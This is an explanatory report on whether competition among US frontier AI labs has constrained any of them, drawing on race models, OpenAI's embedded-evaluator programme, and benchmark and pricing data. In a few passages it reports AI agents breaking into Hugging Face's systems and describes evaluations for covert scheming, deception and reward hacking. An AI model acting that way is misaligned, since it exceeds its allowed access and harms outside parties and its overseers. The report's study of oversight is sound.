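# Whether competition among US frontier AI labs has constrained any one of them

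## What would count as one AI lab constraining another?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models, the large programs behind chatbots, coding assistants and automated office tools, at or near the highest capability available. As of December 2026, any list of American frontier labs would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They compete for the same researchers, customers and government work, and observers disagree about how this competition affects them. In *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, credit competition with giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, a commentary for the Financial Times, blames the deep split between OpenAI and Anthropic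 for a race towards ever more powerful models. Both views could be right, and judging how far each one is requires a definition of what counts as a constraint.

### The labs in December 2026

OpenAI is a private company that sells ChatGPT subscriptions and charges other businesses to use its GPT models. According to the Brazilian report *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic sobre riscos* (2026), on 12 September Altman ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026, citing work on safety and on cooperation with other companies and governments.

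Anthropic sells its Claude models directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). New shareholders got little say. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the seven co-founders keep 50.1% of the vote through a single special share, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors.

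Google DeepMind is Google's AI division and builds the Gemini models, which Google offers in its own app and to business customers. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August, after model delays and a run of senior departures (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He became chair of the division and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the division (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*).

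Mark Zuckerberg is still Meta's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang is its chief AI officer. Meta released its newest models, Muse Wonder, on 12 October. According to Exame's *Novo CEO da Meta?* (2026), Meta sells them to outside developers, inside a coding product, and through a personal assistant.

xAI, Elon Musk's lab and the maker of Grok, is no longer a company of its own. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026 and then listed on the stock market in June. The lab became SpaceXAI, and in October Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI, as Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reports.

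There are a few others besides these five. Microsoft has its own AI division under Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder. Jeff Dean, Alphabet's chief scientist until August, left to start Discovery Loop, which aims to build models that improve themselves with little human help. Google has invested in it, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026).

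### Constraint, acceleration, and three things to constrain

A constraint is a change in what a lab does, against its own preference, that would not have happened without its rivals. A lab that does what it already wanted to do is not constrained, even if a rival did the same thing a week earlier. A change that a judge forces on a lab is not a constraint by its rivals. A chief executive's praise for a rival's caution does not count either if the lab's behavior stays the same.

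Acceleration is the opposite of constraint, in which a lab moves faster or takes less care because of its rivals. Its managers may dislike this just as much. An executive who would gladly slow down if his rivals did is also acting against his preference because of them, but the pressure makes him hurry instead of holding him back.

Two narrower terms help with the cases in between. Matching means that a lab adopts a practice because a rival adopted it first. It counts as constraint only if the lab would have preferred not to adopt the practice. Substitution means that a rival takes the work, customers or staff that another lab refused or lost. It is the usual reason one lab's refusal may not change the outcome.

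It also matters what the rivals are supposed to be constraining. A lab's market position is the easiest to observe and the least informative. In August 2026 Musk renamed a chat group of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to a New York Times account relayed by IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. SpaceX now earns far more from renting out computing power than from Grok. Rivals have plainly limited what xAI can sell, but the episode is not evidence of whether Grok is any safer as a result. At Google, the Engadget writer guessed that pressure to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic caused the summer's upheaval, in which Google also disbanded the team behind AlphaFold, its prize-winning program for predicting the shapes of proteins. If that guess is correct, rivals limited Google's market position while also pushing it to hurry its research.

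A lab's care about safety, such as how long it tests a model, what safeguards it builds and whether it will delay a release, is harder to see. Its use of power is harder still to see, whether over customers who depend on it, governments that want its models, or a public that has no say in those relationships. Altman touched on both in a post of 14 September, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), which named two ways AI progress could go very badly: people lose control of the future to AI, or power becomes concentrated in a single person or company. Competition might well reduce the second danger and worsen the first, since five strong companies can stop any one of them from dominating while all five cut corners on safety. Altman and Brockman come close to admitting this in their November essay, which praises competition but also asks for shared safety standards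 so that more cautious labs do not lose ground to the others.

### A natural experiment, and a weak one

In a natural experiment, a researcher compares similar cases after outside events have changed the factor being studied in only some of them. The American AI industry has some of the features this requires. Five companies build much the same kind of product under the same federal law, and people move between them, but the companies act differently and at different times. When one lab publishes a safety rule, refuses a customer or stops a training run, anyone can watch what the other four do next.

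There is no comparison group for judging whether competition has constrained a lab, because no frontier lab has ever worked without rivals. DeepMind was founded in 2010 and Google bought it in 2014, so OpenAI entered a field that already had a leader when it began in 2015. It is also unclear what a world without rivals would look like. It might have one enormous company, a government project, or a slower field that had never attracted so much money, and a lab might behave quite differently in each. Even a single American lab would have had Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

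There are also only five labs, all in one industry, so a pattern among them could come from competition or from their chief executives' temperaments.

Forces other than competition also act on all the labs at once. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that by early October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission had opened an industry-wide inquiry, and leaders of the main labs had signed an accord at the White House that commits them to outside auditors. A coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Shareholders are a newer influence. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic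 CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*), which suggests he expected both. If two labs become more careful in the same month, they may be responding to the same regulator rather than to each other.

The companies also have financial ties to one another. Google and Amazon each hold Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal, and Google plans to invest up to $40 billion in the company. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, reportedly for about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, according to IBTimes UK. Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month under a similar contract. A company that gains when its competitor prospers has mixed incentives to compete hard against it, so these companies are not independent enough for a clean comparison.

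Secrecy weakens the inference further. OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. If so, rivals can constrain it only through conduct it can see, such as releases, published rules and public promises, and outsiders see less than OpenAI does.

### Four questions for any case

There is no comparison group, so the remaining method is to take one decision at a time and work out how it came about, much as a historian would. Four questions are the most useful for this.

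1. What did the lab do differently? The comparison is with its own earlier practice, and it should rest on what the lab did after the announcement as well as on the announcement.
2. Did it cost the lab anything? Money, time, a customer or a lead given up is the best outward sign that the change went against the lab's preference.
3. Did the people who decided name a rival as the reason? A remark made at the time, or in private, is worth more than a later one.
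4. Could something other than a rival explain it? A law, a lawsuit, an accident or a plan already under way are the usual candidates.

None of the answers is proof by itself. For example, the fact that a decision was expensive does not show why a company made it. In a reply to a critic, Amodei listed decisions that had been expensive for Anthropic, including delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial. But he reports Amodei's own point that one could suggest an ulterior motive for every item, and adds that other considerations had forced several of the decisions.

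Executives' statements can overstate or understate how much rivals constrain them. A chief executive who wants to go fast has a reason to blame rivals, and one who has copied a rival has a reason to keep quiet about it. Competition law is another reason to keep quiet, since companies that agree among themselves how fast to develop a product may break it. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Amodei has asked Washington for a narrow waiver so that labs can talk to each other about safety. "Nobody outside knows" is therefore a legitimate answer to any of the four, and often the right one.

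### Altman's pledge, put to the questions

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Among other things, it proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. Constantin reports that in Anthropic's version they get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* quotes Altman's reply on X, posted within a day, that this was "a great idea, and we will do the same". This looks like a clear example of one lab influencing another.

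OpenAI did change what it was doing, but by less than the pledge implied, because it already used outside testers. It had supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside checks on risks including deception, long stretches of unsupervised work and offensive hacking. Outsiders had also already visited OpenAI after its own AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

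OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced longer stays by four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. The assessments add outside scrutiny of models during training and internal use, well before any release.

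OpenAI's embedded evaluators have less access than its employees. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any staff OpenAI has not approved in advance. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. None of the four evaluators can read the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains about this in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story reposted by HeadTopics. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but says it does not meet Altman's commitment.

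OpenAI has given no figure for the burden this places on it, and one would be hard to calculate. The company is spending staff time, exposing sensitive material and risking an embarrassing report, since it may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The limits that critics object to also reduce this burden.

One test is whether the people who made the decision named a rival. In September, Altman did so unusually clearly, writing that he agreed with "Dario" (Amodei). But he added that pacing had been a main topic of discussion inside OpenAI for weeks, which suggests that OpenAI was already receptive to Amodei's view. In November, OpenAI presented the programme as a way of keeping its commitments under the White House accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, did not mention Altman's pledge.

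There are many other possible explanations. The Hugging Face break-in had already brought investigators on site. Safety researchers had resigned from both companies and accused the industry of racing without adequate controls. The accord and the federal inquiry followed within weeks. One date does favour the rival as the cause. On 22 September, before the accord, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That was ten days after the pledge, so OpenAI either drafted them quickly or began the work before Altman posted anything, and the public record does not show which.

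This is best read as partial matching. Anthropic's step probably fixed the timing and wording of Altman's promise, but there is little sign that it made OpenAI do something it did not want to do. OpenAI has not yet provided employee-like access, the part of the pledge most likely to have been a burden to it. The case would look more like constraint if OpenAI widened that access after Anthropic's evaluators had received more, and gave that as its reason. OpenAI also does not easily look worse by comparison, because Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays directly and already runs a joint business group with. A number of evaluators had argued in an open letter that people in that role should have no other significant business with the lab they assess.

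## Why might competition make labs more careful, and why might it make them less?

Altman's quick reply to Amodei in September could have been an early step towards shared caution, or an easy gesture between two companies that kept racing. Which is more plausible depends partly on how rivals generally behave. Economists and philosophers who model technology races mostly expect labs to take less care so they can finish first, while Anthropic's leaders expect labs to copy one another's responsible practices because staff and customers reward the labs that have them.

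### A race in which care costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the acceleration theory a simple mathematical form. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

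A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 after a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ determines how much skill matters. When µ is large, teams differ widely in capability and skimping on safety rarely changes the winner. When µ is small, a team can win mainly by skimping.

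Armstrong and colleagues solve for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team gains by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But with n teams it would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now more likely to end in disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, at

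s = µ / (e × n)

If µ is at least e × n, nobody cuts at all.

If two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both take full precautions, each wins half the time and the AI always works, so each can expect a payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 0.6 and its AI works nine times in ten, so its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. The other team has the same incentive, and the cutting stops only when both reach s = 0.5. At that point, a team that alone raised or lowered its safety by 0.1 would reduce its expected payoff from 0.25 to about 0.24. The chance of disaster is then one half, and each team can expect half the payoff it would have had if both had stayed careful.

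Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
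| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 6 | 0% | 4% | 16% |
| 3 teams, e = 1, µ = 6 | 0% | 3% | 22% |

Less enmity and a larger role for skill both reduce the danger. More teams usually increase it, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, as in the last two rows. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

"Racing to the Precipice" models an AI race in which teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own, a result the paper calls surprising. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, which measures how much teams mind a rival winning. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.25 ahead takes only a quarter of full precautions, because if it took more, the runner-up could profitably cut corners and overtake it. A lead of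 at least e allows full precautions, so the dangerous situation in this model is a close race that everyone can see is close.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that position in a race affects safety choices. The researchers paired people, had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and tested whether the level of risk, the players' own taste for risk or the state of the race drove their choices. The main result was that falling behind drove unsafe choices. However, the players were individuals in a game, without a company's board, lawyers and customers.

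The model of Armstrong and colleagues leaves those out too. It has a single race with one finish, and no accidents short of disaster that anyone could learn from. Teams also choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other afterwards, which matters a great deal.

### When rivals can agree to take care

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) why drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety, since they too gain by selling early. They answered that regulation, lawsuits and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. They thought these pressures were weaker in AI because buyers could not judge how safe a system was, much of the harm would fall on people who had bought nothing, and there was little AI regulation at the time.

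Labs in that position have what economists call a collective action problem. Each would be better off if all took care, but each expects to gain by cutting care itself. Let p be the probability that one lab assigns to the other taking care. Taking care is rational for it if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

where a is its payoff if both take care, b if it alone does, c if it alone cuts care, and d if both cut it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a = 3, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1. The left side is then 3p and the right side is 4p + 1, so cutting care always pays, however much the lab trusts its rival. If the threat of lawsuits brings c down from 5 to 2, the right side becomes p + 1, and taking care pays whenever p is above one half. Trust did not matter before the change, and now it decides the outcome.

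Askell and colleagues use an inequality to show that labs are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other more, gain more if all of them are careful, lose less by being careful alone, gain less by exploiting a careful rival, and lose more if all of them are careless. Cooperation is harder between close competitors, because a small cheat can change who is ahead. In 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to advanced AI first, and Askell and colleagues cite this promise as a way to avoid a race between close competitors.

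Their argument assumes that being first is very valuable, but they note that late entrants in many industries do better than pioneers. If that were true of AI, labs would have less reason to skimp on safety. Industry self-regulation also has a mixed record. They report that the American nuclear industry's inspection body has generally worked better than the chemical industry's equivalent, perhaps because a government regulator can back it with sanctions.

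### Newer models

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to quantify the race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper models a race from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Labs have two reasons to hurry besides ordinary impatience. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds, although a catastrophe would destroy every lab's stake.

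Gan expresses this as a hurdle, the reduction in danger that would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. For a lab racing against others, the hurdle is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ how much a month's lead helps in winning the prize, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs and Gan's values (r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075, π = 0.5), it comes to about 8.3% a month. If one rule bound all three labs, the hurdle would be just r, or 0.25%.

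In the baseline version of Gan's model, each lab races harder when there are more labs. Two labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three labs put in 50% and face a 75% chance, and four put in 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% chance. A common rule for three labs would lengthen the race from 18 months to 69 and cut the risk to 6%.

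These percentages are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and Gan set κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on research. The effect of adding labs also depends partly on the assumption that the labs divide a fixed total of danger among themselves. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount, research effort can fall as labs are added, although total risk still rises with each added lab over the range Gan tried, one to five.

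One lab can influence the others even in this model. If it cuts capability research almost to nothing, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what a common rule would achieve. The rivals slow down by choice rather than under constraint, because they have less to gain by hurrying when one competitor is almost out of the contest. Gan finds that with a smaller commercial prize, rivals would respond to modest restraint by speeding up.

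*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes a larger change to the theory. It models two firms that care only about profit, each of which can race, slow down or stop at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed, g, slower than a firm can race. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

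Whether the firms race or pace themselves depends on how that risk compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g) × (α − β) and (1 − g) × α, where α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profits and β how much its rival's progress lowers them. Below the lower cutoff, racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not. Above the upper one, racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium but pacing still is, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria. In one of the paper's examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0 and the risk is 0.9, so one pair of firms could race while an identical pair paces. A leader who expects its rival to race regardless does slightly better by racing too, earning 0.3448 on the model's scale against 0.3396 for slowing down.

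In this middle range, a rival can constrain a firm. The firm would profit from pulling ahead if the other did not respond, but it holds back because it fears the other would then race too, leaving both worse off. In the older models, fear of a rival makes labs speed up instead.

Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of information. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but their teams act only once, so a trailing team can use the knowledge only to decide how far to cut safety. Firms that keep watching each other can use it to deter cheating. When firms can hide unreleased models, a cheat can build up a lead before its rival notices, and pacing in the middle range survives only if that delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten it. Frontier labs release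 models several times a year and study each other's releases, so they look more like firms that keep watching each other than teams that act once.

The result is still fragile. There are only two firms, and safety knowledge grows at the same rate whatever they do, so the model leaves out the possibility that a firm neglects safety research. Both firms agree on how dangerous the race is, unlike the heads of real labs. If the firms start too far ahead of safety knowledge, they race anyway.

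### Leaving and complaining

None of these models includes employees or customers who could make a lab change. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the classic account of how such people discipline an organisation. People who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave, by buying elsewhere or resigning, which Hirschman called exit. Or they can stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty matters because it keeps people around long enough to complain.

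Managers have more reason to listen to complaints from people who could easily leave. But easy exit can also weaken complaints, because the people who care most about quality, and are most likely to object, are often the first to go. Hirschman also noticed that competition can fail when all the sellers have the same fault. Unhappy customers then move from firm to firm, each firm gains about as many as it loses, and none has much reason to improve.

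A researcher who worries about safety at one AI lab can find similar work at another, which gives a threat to resign some force. But the same ease of movement can leave a lab without its internal critics. If the researcher objects to the speed of the whole industry, moving to another frontier lab does not slow the industry down and may speed up the new employer.

Managers also learn little from a resignation or a rejected job offer by itself. They know that someone chose a rival but may have to guess why.

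### The race to the top

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) describes the race to the top as showing by example that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and public analyses of risk can improve outside oversight. He says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

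His main example is hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and by his account many joined because of its reputation for a responsible practice he calls X. When one of them accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He writes that once a few have done so, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. These candidates use both what Hirschman calls exit and what he calls voice, since they take their labour elsewhere and tell the companies why.

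This might work better with researchers than with customers, because researchers can often judge a lab's practices, whereas Askell and colleagues worried that buyers could not tell a safe AI system from an unsafe one. Labs also compete hard for a small number of such researchers. If a lab adopted an expensive practice only because it was losing candidates, that would be a constraint in the strict sense. But Amodei is the only source for the pattern he describes, and he names neither a practice nor a company. A company can also become much more interested in a practice without adopting it.

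He also admits to what he calls a real tension. The race to the top works better for the company in the lead, which can pull the others up more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a note that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind. He concedes that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, but he thinks its record supports the strategy overall.

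Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to race to the top on safety, and so draws its rivals into both races. He thinks this might be reasonable if the top were high enough, but that Anthropic's standard of care is still badly inadequate. He also doubts that Anthropic needs to lead, since Amodei concedes that a lab can race to the top from second place.

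Mowshowitz likes the hiring story but sees how it could mislead. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic need to fit its culture, so they may mention X whether or not it affected their decision. The company they turn down would then get a false impression of how much X matters in recruiting. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

Another objection is to the strategy's assumption that the right choices can make the risks very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that getting the risks that low would take many years of slowing down. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. If he is right, American labs could copy each other's best practices perfectly and still not be safe.

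The second-place objection seems the most damaging, because Amodei grants its premise. Leading gives Anthropic extra influence but leaves everyone less time, and nobody has measured either effect. In Gan's model, adding a third racing lab to two raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, which suggests that a lab entering the race to improve it has a large added risk to offset. But the labs in the model cannot copy each other's safety practices, so it cannot show whether the newcomer would succeed.

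### Where the predictions differ

Amodei accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", so both theories can be true of the same industry and even of the same lab. Much of what labs do in public fits either theory. A lab might publish a safety framework soon after its rival because it wants the same recruits, or because the document takes little effort and doesn't slow it down.

The two theories make different predictions about what happens when the gap between labs closes. If acceleration dominates, a lab with a comfortable lead should take more care, then shorten its tests or drop a safeguard as a rival catches up. A strong new entrant should also make the established labs less careful. Amodei's theory doesn't predict either effect. It predicts that practices spread from the labs researchers most want to join, and that a lab that has just lost people because it lacked a practice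 will be among the first to adopt it.

Job candidates and customers can reward only what they can see, so a race to the top should improve published policies, outside assessments and anything else a recruit can ask about in an interview. It gives a lab little reason to be careful where outsiders can't inspect its work, such as in how long it tests a model that only its own staff use. Race models predict that labs will become less careful there too, and probably there first. Fudenberg and Koh predict that if two labs can see each other's unreleased work and both think the danger is high, each may slow down without any law or reward, and either may speed up again once it catches the other cheating.

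The hardest test of why rivals adopted a practice comes when the lab that started it gives it up. If they adopted it because good researchers insist on it, they should keep it, and might even use it to hire people away from the lab that dropped it. If they adopted it only because it was little burden while everyone else was doing the same, they should drop it soon afterwards.

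## Has competition stopped any lab from gaining a lasting lead?

The race models and Amodei's race to the top both give a special role to a lab with a comfortable lead. Public tests suggest that no lab has had such a lead since early 2024. But those tests mostly cover released models, and several competitors own shares in one another or sell one another computing power, so a change at the top of a ranking can matter less than it seems.

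### How long a lab stays first

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of dozens of tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between then and July 2026, when Epoch published its analysis, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest lead since GPT-4, at a little over three months.

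That median describes models, and a lab can replace its own model at the top. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 times when the record passed from one lab to another between March 2023 and November 2026, or about one every three months since GPT-4 lost first place. If the two counts are comparable, at least five of the 17 changes were a lab replacing its own model.

Epoch's scores for individual models show how frequent changes in the top model can hide one lab's longer hold on first place. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.4 on 18 November 2025, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro at 150.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro passed it 23 days later with 154.7. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models on 5 February 2026, which scored 155.6 and 155.9 respectively. In June Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, against 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released in April. Epoch's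 margin of uncertainty on each of these two scores spans more than ten points, so they don't establish which model was better. On these figures OpenAI was first, or too close to first to separate, for most of the ten months from August 2025 to June 2026, even though each of its models led for only weeks or months.

Only a few companies also compete for first place. Epoch AI finds that American labs have built every model at the frontier of its index since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Meta's Muse Spark scored 154.6 in April 2026, when OpenAI already had a model at 157.9. The top labs by late 2026 were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the frequent changes of lead were among those three companies.

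### Google's year

Google lost and regained its position in 2026. The scores below come from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models.

| Date in 2026 | First place | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| January | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 (50) | Anthropic and Google close behind |
| February | Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (57) | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 (53) |
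| 27 October | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (57) |
| 28 October | Google, Gemini 4 Carbon (59) | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 (58) |
| 17 November | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra (about 62) |

The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* describes a three-way tie at the start of the year. In February, The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Google led by four points and that its model cost less than half as much to test as its rivals'. By September, The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* describes Google as trailing both Anthropic and OpenAI. In late October, Google's new Gemini 4 Argon scored 50, eight points behind the leader. Gemini 4 Carbon then put Google back in first place by a single point, but Anthropic overtook it less than three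 weeks later.

The October figures also show how much a ranking depends on the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) had rebuilt its index a day before Google announced Carbon, replacing or updating several tests and giving more weight to ones with private questions. The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download, grew from 3 points to 12. A one-point lead could easily disappear under a different mix of tests. Companies also lead on different kinds of work. In results collected by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% to Carbon's 61.2% on a coding test, but 51.4% to Carbon's 53.9% on a test of business tasks.

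Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's new head, credits Google's recovery to recursive self-improvement, or using AI systems to build better ones. Mathur reports that he called a place at the frontier "priority zero". Alphabet expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects this year. A company with that much money can be behind for months and still catch up, which makes it hard for any other lab to turn a lead into dominance. A smaller company without that money would struggle to do what Google did.

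### Revenue and prices

Rankings matter to a lab mainly if customers act on them, and Anthropic's revenue suggests that many do. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, about 14 times the figure a year earlier. Second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, compared with $4.6 billion for all of 2025. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year grew from under 1,000 to almost 12,000 in twelve months.

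OpenAI publishes no audited accounts, so any comparison of its revenue with Anthropic's is rough. OpenAI put its annualised revenue above $20 billion at the end of 2025, when Anthropic's was about $9 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In late September 2026 Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue multiplied by four comes to $46 billion. Anthropic has therefore gained a good deal of ground on OpenAI, though the two 2026 figures are from different dates. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, but he expects it to pick up again.

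Google's own evidence is weaker. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, had become the model with the most daily users in Google's app and its coding product, and that people "were prepared to move to different platforms" for something better. He gave no user numbers or market share (Mint, 2026).

OpenAI raised its prices before cutting them. In September it launched GPT-6 Astra at 2.5 times the price of its previous flagship (李, 2026, *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*). It charged $10 per million input tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads, and $50 per million output tokens, the ones it writes. In November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, less than its predecessor. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as Fable 5.2, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra.

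The identical prices suggest that OpenAI matched Anthropic, but OpenAI did not name Anthropic as the reason, and its costs may have fallen too. Press accounts tend to describe price cuts as responses to rivals even when they may not be. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* says that OpenAI "answered" Gemini 4 Carbon by halving the price of its mid-tier model, GPT-6.1 Terra. But by the article's own dates, OpenAI released Terra on 26 October, two days before Google announced Carbon.

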